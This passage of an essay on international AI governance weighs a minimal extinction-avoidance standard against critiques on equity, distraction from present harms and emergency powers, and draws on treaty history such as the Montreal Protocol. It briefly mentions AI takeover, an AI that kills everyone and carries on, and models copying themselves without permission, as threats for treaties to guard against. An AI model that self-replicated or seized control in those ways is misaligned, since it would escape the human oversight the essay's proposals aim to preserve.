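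Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a standard limited to extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves assume that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they recommend studying extinction separately from which futures are desirable. The minimal survival standard would also allow a permanent ban on superintelligence, so it doesn't commit anyone to a transhumanist future.

The minimal survival standard's requirement of human control is less neutral, because somebody has to decide whose control counts. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that most of these countries lack the means to build or govern AI. They risk lasting dependence on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data. If a foreign company runs the software in a country's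 hospitals and tax offices, humans control it, but the country's residents don't. They have good reason to fear an AI that nobody can stop, but the standard doesn't protect them from one that only a foreign company can stop.

### Whose world would end?

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, a 2018 essay about climate change, the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte objects to stories in which a stable present gives way to a dreadful future. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through what others dread, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the destruction of their cultures. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States moved Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to adapt to a different climate and lost ancient ties to the plants and animals of their homeland. Whyte thinks their ancestors would have seen the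 present as a dystopia.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, make a harsher accusation against popular and academic writing on extinction and global catastrophe. They ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" and conclude that this writing is motivated by a desire to secure "white futures" rather than by general concern for the future.

Mitchell and Chaudhury also criticised the economist Robin Hanson, who had proposed protecting humanity from extinction by stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was safe to come out. They took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he meant to hire them, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. He has an obvious interest in defending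 himself, but the passage he quotes from his chapter does not mention force. It does assume that survivors would progress to farming and then industry, a milder form of the assumption that Cremer and Kemp find in Ord.

Even if some authors had bad motives, extinction would be no less bad for Indigenous peoples, who would die with everyone else. Whyte's essay itself contains a reason to prevent it. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and Whyte describes people asking how they can be good ancestors to those who come after them. This is close to Scheffler's idea that people's lives depend on later generations, and it does not rely on utilitarianism.

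But Whyte's history also exposes a gap in the minimal survival standard, which protects the species but not any particular people. An AI transition could meet the standard even if every small nation lost its land to data centres and only three living languages remained. Supporters can reasonably answer that the standard was never meant to be sufficient, as long as they don't treat survival as a justification for such losses.

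### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

At a February 2025 event transcribed by Brookings (2025), one speaker called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" whose followers ignored present harms. The speaker said data centres were draining water and power in the Pacific while the sea rose. Many critics in rich countries also think that fear of extinction draws attention and money away from problems such as biased algorithms. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

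The critics often add that AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) explains that such talk makes the technology sound extremely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and that it can shape regulation in the companies' favour. Whether the companies benefit depends on the policy proposed alongside it. An executive who warns that AI might end the world but asks for no limits gets free publicity. A prohibition on superintelligence, however, would block what several of the companies are racing to build, and the heads of the three leading companies did not sign the 2025 statement calling for one.

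In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider four ways the distraction might work. Existential-risk talk might increase investment in AI, help technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to legislate only for the future. They find little support for any of these. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

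One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper's examples show that politicians have continued to deal with present harms, but they cannot show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Experiments can test that question for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those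 outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *present* harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

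| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
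| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clearly significant change was an increase in concern. The fall in perceived impact was the one result that pointed towards distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

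This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short term. It is little evidence about institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters worry about both dangers, a regulator that assigns inspectors to one has fewer for the other.

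*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A theme that mobilises so few people is unlikely to be crowding out the others in public debate. But the result is awkward for campaigners who want to build a coalition on survival, and it counts against Scott Alexander's advice to lead with the danger that everyone might die. It may also help explain why the Pro-Human AI Declaration included so many other issues.

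Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, then the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent.

### Who gives up growth?

For governments in poorer countries, the cost of safety is a more practical worry than where the idea came from. The South Centre calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The Africa Declaration on AI, from a 2025 summit in Kigali, also emphasised development and gave less attention to systemic risk, according to Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions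 rich countries' habit of treating existential risk as the most important danger, though it does not dismiss the risk itself. It also asks whose livelihood is at stake.

Worry about advanced AI extends beyond rich countries. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), a paper on how Global South countries could influence AI governance, calls the concern about misaligned AI "well-grounded". At a 2026 summit in India, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex that she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Kenya's ambassador Philip Thigo complained about the Global South's exclusion from safety discussions, not about the discussions themselves (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*).

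Brookings argues that safety makes lasting innovation possible, partly because systemic shocks will probably do the most harm in the countries least able to absorb them. This is convincing for cyberattacks or faulty hospital software, but less so for a long halt on the most advanced AI, which might delay cheap medicine for people with no good alternative.

Unequal losses from a delay could divide two countries that agree on everything else. Under the waiting formula, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than (1 − p1)c. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points, from 8 to 5 per cent. A rich country that loses 1 per cent of the benefits needs a reduction of only 0.95 points, so it supports the delay. A poor country that loses 4 per cent needs 3.8 points, so it refuses. If the rich country shares enough medicine and technology to cut the poor country's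 loss to 3 per cent, the poor country's threshold falls to 2.85 points and both can agree.

Real offers have been modest. António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. That is less than 50 cents per person in those countries.

The form of the limit also affects which countries it favours. A cap on the most powerful systems would affect the United States and China first, and other countries could catch up until they reached the cap. But if every new large data centre needed an international licence, countries that already had such centres would keep their advantage, and the rest would need permission to build any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar division between countries that already had nuclear weapons and those that did not.

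Today, the two leading powers could agree on a red line even if poor countries refused. Their refusal would matter more if developers could move to a country outside the agreement. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* also warns that leaving these countries out could encourage rival coalitions, citing an AI study group that China announced within the BRICS alliance of large emerging economies.

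### Emergency powers

Governments often use a threat to justify powers they would not otherwise get. Cremer and Kemp call this the "Stomp Reflex" and argue that governments could use extinction, the largest possible threat, to justify the most extreme measures. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowing the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. In response to the nuclear threat, the country gave the president sole authority to launch a nuclear war and kept unprecedented secrecy around the weapons.

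Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. That doesn't prove the provisions caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is especially hard to manage.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field itself is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagined somebody inventing a technology that would destroy civilisation by default, such as an easily made nuclear bomb. He suggested that a world government or something similar might then be necessary, along with constant surveillance. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could intervene before anybody used the technology. Bostrom's argument was conditional, and he wasn't describing current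 AI. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it with policy recommendations, and that an aspiring autocrat could easily leave out the conditions.

Such abuse does not require talk of extinction. Most of Cremer and Kemp's historical cases, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the War on Terror, involved ordinary enemies, and a government could just as easily use disinformation or crime as an excuse. Sears found that states rarely take extraordinary action to protect all humanity, so a government is more likely to claim new powers to protect its own nation from a rival's AI. *Apocalypse from Below* describes some political theorists who link apocalyptic thinking to authoritarian politics and others who defend its value.

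The minimal survival standard is still unusually open to this kind of abuse, because even a world dictatorship could meet it. Rich countries can compensate poor ones for slower growth, but nobody can compensate people who have permanently lost the power to remove their rulers. Anyone who fears that outcome has good reason to reject an agreement based on survival and control alone, even if they share both aims.

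Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposed measures and a wider public to approve them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Assemblies could help decide in advance which powers are acceptable. But they would be too slow for an emergency that lasts a few hours, and China is unlikely to accept their decisions.

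An agreement could also limit the powers directly. It could let inspectors enter data centres and chip factories but not read people's messages, make emergency measures expire unless a legislature renews them, and let courts end those measures early. These clauses would make the agreement safer for citizens, but it would no longer be minimal, and some of the governments whose signatures matter most might refuse to sign.

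## Whether a minimal agreement helps or hinders deeper cooperation

A government that refuses clauses on courts and surveillance today might accept them in ten years, so campaigners could start with survival and control and add the rest later. A small agreement might make the next one easier by giving officials practice in dealing with each other and paying for the first inspectors. But cooperation might also never go beyond what the least willing party accepts at the start, because governments can tell their voters that they have dealt with the problem. This seems to have happened with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which removed most of the fallout that had frightened people while the superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

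### The least willing party

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, proposed the law of the least ambitious programme. According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that states weigh the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains. Under these assumptions, negotiators who consider a rule purely on its merits will get only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party."

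Suppose three governments discuss outside testing of powerful AI models. The first would let inspectors into its companies, the second would share test results, and the third wants only a yearly meeting. If all three have to agree, they get a yearly meeting. Underdal later added that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, can limit it in this way. If the third government has no advanced AI, the other two can go ahead without it, but they can't if it is the United States or China. He also accepted that persuasion, payment or pressure sometimes changes a reluctant government's mind.

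Hovi and Sprinz think the law applies less often than people suppose, partly because some international bodies vote by majority. But in their figures from a database of environmental agreements, members decide by unanimity or consensus in 79 per cent of cases, although the formal rules call for it in only 47 per cent.

Their better point is that once a rule exists, failure to agree usually leaves it in place, and whoever likes it most can block its repeal. Underdal assumed that without agreement each state goes its own way, which is true only before there is a rule. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto their removal.

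A minimal AI rule could therefore be hard to weaken as well as hard to strengthen, as long as it continues by default and leaving would hurt the party that left. New START had a fixed end date, so keeping its limits after that date required the consent of the less willing party.

### Good compliance with easy rules

A theory of treaty compliance also supports the hopeful prediction. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. On their account, most violations come from vague wording, a lack of means or unexpected economic and social change, so consultation and technical help work better than sanctions. If they are right, a small agreement could grow considerably before anyone had to enforce it.

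Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. Its orchestras make about as many mistakes as those in a rival district that cut nothing, but only because they have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Governments likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. A more useful measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

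Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, agree to cut them, and punish cheating by raising them again. A two-period punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

World trade rules developed roughly as the model predicts. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When negotiators agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also changed the rule so that retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Governments around the Mediterranean, by contrast, dropped any meaningful limit on dumping to reach consensus on a plan to protect the sea, and pollution increased.

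Oil tankers are a more hopeful case. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could watch them, and ships discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and inspectors could check for these tanks in port. A ship without the right certificate risked detention, which cost about $20,000 a day in lost business, and almost all tankers complied.

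An AI agreement would probably need a similar change of target. A state that secretly completed a superintelligence might be beyond punishment, so any penalty has to come before completion. Rules about chips and data centres would give inspectors something to check during development, as the ballast tanks did.

The arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War are hard to reconcile with this theory because they required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it makes their claim harder to test.

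### From research to a ban

The best evidence for starting with a minimal agreement comes from international efforts to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, might be destroying the layer. Governments disagreed about the science, and industry had no obvious substitutes.

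In March 1985, countries adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which did not limit any chemical. Members promised to study the ozone layer, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" according to their means. They also set up a regular conference to review the science and adopt protocols, which are further treaties under the convention. Members would seek consensus on amendments to the convention, but as a last resort three-quarters of those voting could adopt one. An amendment would still apply only to countries that ratified it, so a majority could not bind the rest.

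Shortly after the convention opened for signature, the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, according to the OECD. In September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Developed countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement so that factories could not move there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

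The Montreal Protocol included a procedure for tightening its limits. Starting in 1990, members had to assess at least every four years whether the controls were adequate (UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* reproduces the clause). If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority that met certain conditions could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment.

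Members used the procedure at the first opportunity. In London in June 1990, they adopted the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) based on those assessments, along with an amendment that covered more chemicals. The International Energy Agency's *Montreal Protocol* reports that the London amendment set 2000 as the end date for CFCs and halons, banned trade in the newly added chemicals with non-members, and created a fund to help developing countries comply. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. By September 2009 every UN member state belonged to both treaties, a first in UN history according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

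Downs and colleagues are less impressed by the Montreal Protocol. They cite economists who found that it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cutbacks came before ratification. But companies may have cut early because they expected regulation, in which case the negotiations deserve some of the credit. The economists' finding also casts less doubt on the complete phase-out that followed. This came with trade restrictions and money, so it is compatible with the theory that deeper cooperation needs enforcement.

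The ozone case is weaker evidence for AI because each further step on ozone became easier to agree on. The science became clearer and companies found substitutes for CFCs, so governments had less to give up. Limits on AI could instead become harder to agree on, because governments give up more when they limit a more useful technology. Easier verification or progress on alignment would help, but neither is certain to come in time. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on talks and an alert channel, which resembles the 1985 agreement to exchange information on ozone. Moving from that agreement to a ban on CFCs took new evidence, affordable alternatives and a procedure for adopting limits.

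### Is survival too low a target?

Someone who follows Maxipok might not mind very much if an agreement on survival never got any deeper, because the only goal of that rule is to avoid existential catastrophe. Unlike the minimal survival standard, Maxipok counts a permanent global tyranny as a failure, but it does not distinguish between an acceptable future and a wonderful one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that focusing almost entirely on reducing existential risk makes sense only if possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one near-worthless and the other extremely good, and nothing people do can produce a future outside them. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it were true, moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one would be almost all that mattered.

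In the paper's example of what can go wrong, terrorists might soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent.

Let extinction score 0 and a surviving future without the world government score 100. Keeping things as they are is worth 0.99 × 100, or 99, while the world government is worth 95. The paper separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it, with b for the present course and x for the alternative. The total change is

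(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The gain from lower risk is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the change in quality is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4 points, although Maxipok recommends it.

The answer depends on how much risk the world government removes.

| Extinction risk without a world government | Score without it | Score with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 95 |
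| 5% | 95 | 95 |
| 10% | 90 | 95 |

Anyone who puts the risk from AI above 10 per cent, as several researchers do, could use the same arithmetic to defend very intrusive measures. They would have to believe that the measures would remove the whole risk and reduce the future's value by only 5 per cent, but a permanent authoritarian government could easily reduce it by more.

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) also separates survival from the quality of what follows. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would achieve only 10 per cent of its potential if it did, the future has an expected value of 8 points out of 100. Making survival certain adds 2 points, while doubling the quality of the surviving future adds 8.

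### The case for two clusters

Dichotomy has some plausibility, and MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of it. One is that perhaps any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually work out how to live and get close to the best possible future. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

There may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations may come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that there is a similar limit to how bad a future can be. Futures in which civilisation survives could then range from excellent to dreadful, and making a dreadful one less bad could matter a great deal.

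A third possibility is that the best way to use matter and energy creates thousands of times more value than almost any other, making other futures nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Even if it is true, several groups might divide the resources, and only some might use their share well. If those groups controlled 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of the possible value, which is in neither cluster.

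Even without Dichotomy, someone might focus on extinction because its effects last, while everything else fades as empires fall and constitutions change. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. They think a permanent arrangement of power or values is at least as likely this century as extinction. They also point out that the argument from fading effects supports preserving only *some* civilisation of human origin. That could be an AI that killed everyone and carried on, so the argument gives no reason to ensure that humans survive.

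Defenders of Maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, so one case where it gives bad advice doesn't refute it. It should be judged by whether people would do better with another rule, and "improve whatever becomes permanent" is much harder to follow. A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough to support a rule of thumb. If most permanent mistakes would destroy at least nine-tenths of the future's value, they count as existential catastrophes, and Maxipok already tells people to avoid them.

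The other reply concerns rivals such as the United States and China, which could probably both accept the first half of the world government example, in which the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0. They would not agree on the second half, because an official who values order over diversity might score the same government at 105, and no research on terrorism would settle the matter. This is a good reason to leave the quality of the future out of a treaty between rivals, though it doesn't show that quality is unimportant.

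The objection is also much stronger against Maxipok than against the minimal survival standard. Maxipok is a rule about what to maximise, whereas the standard only sets a condition. A government can insist on survival and human control and still refuse the world government, even though 99 is more than 95. The danger is that the government treats the condition as its only goal, or meets it in a way that rules out anything better.

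### Viatopia

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes a goal between bare survival and a finished picture of the good life. He calls it viatopia, a stage at which society has not yet reached a near-best future but is heading for one. People could work towards it without knowing what that future looks like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill distrusts utopias because each generation's perfect society has looked terrible to its descendants. But he thinks solving urgent problems one at a time will not be enough when superintelligence brings many at once. He also thinks some choices require a sense of direction, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to gain wisdom.

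He borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods and suggests some equivalents for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. Most economic policymakers would accept that list, though a deep ecologist might reject abundance. Rival powers might also want technology for themselves but not for each other, which makes it hard to call technology a shared good.

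MacAskill's other conditions are more contentious. He wants to keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments win, and help people realise what they value. A government that jails its critics would have to reform itself to meet these conditions. Some religious believers might welcome reflection but deny that humanity's destination is still an open question. MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which people who dislike them could call a form of lock-in.

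One reader objected that if "we" were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would have had it already. That is a little unfair, since people can accept fair conditions for an argument before they agree on its conclusion, but it is still a serious problem when governments disagree about the conditions. MacAskill's precise definition of viatopia doesn't help these governments, because it requires at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible future, and governments with different ideas of the best future would measure that differently.

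Viatopia would probably attract less agreement than survival, but more than any particular utopia. Rivals are most likely to be interested in its aim of keeping futures open, because each has reason to fear that the other will make its power permanent. But a government that expects to win has less reason to promise restraint.

### What would let an agreement deepen

The Montreal Protocol's members committed themselves to a review before they knew what it would find. An AI agreement would need reviews much more often than every four years, and the results would have to change its rules. The United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of other countries bind them, but they might agree in advance to limits that tighten automatically. For example, they could agree that if a model passes a set test for copying itself without permission, a stricter limit on training takes effect after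 30 days. Such a rule is easier to accept while nobody knows whose model will pass first.

Reviewers also need information they can trust. The Biological Weapons Convention has never acquired inspectors, so its parties have little basis for deciding whether to tighten it. A verification body for AI could begin with a narrow job, such as counting advanced chips, and take on more as governments came to trust it. Under the Vienna Convention, a body that receives confidential information must combine it with other data before sharing it, so that nobody can identify any one country's secrets. An AI body could use the same rule, but concealing each country's figures would be harder with only two or three leading AI powers, because each could subtract its own from the total.

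Countries also have to gain something by joining and lose something by staying out. The ozone treaties used trade and money as incentives, and an AI agreement could offer access to chips or to medical AI. It may be best to start with only the countries that matter most. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the world trade system had its strongest effects when it had the fewest members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that admitting members in sequence greatly reduces the tradeoff between wide membership and deep cooperation. Much of the appeal of a campaign for survival is that so many people can support it, but waiting for all of them to agree on a treaty may make the treaty shallow.

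Finally, the first agreement must not make a better one impossible. MacAskill and Assadi recommend reauthorisation clauses, under which major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. In a ban on dangerous AI, such a clause would have the same weakness as New START's end date, because one unwilling power could end the ban by doing nothing. Drafters could instead make the ban last until the parties agreed that the technology was safe, using a test and a voting rule written into the text so that no single government could prolong the ban forever. The emergency powers governments had taken to enforce the ban would still expire every few years unless legislatures renewed them.
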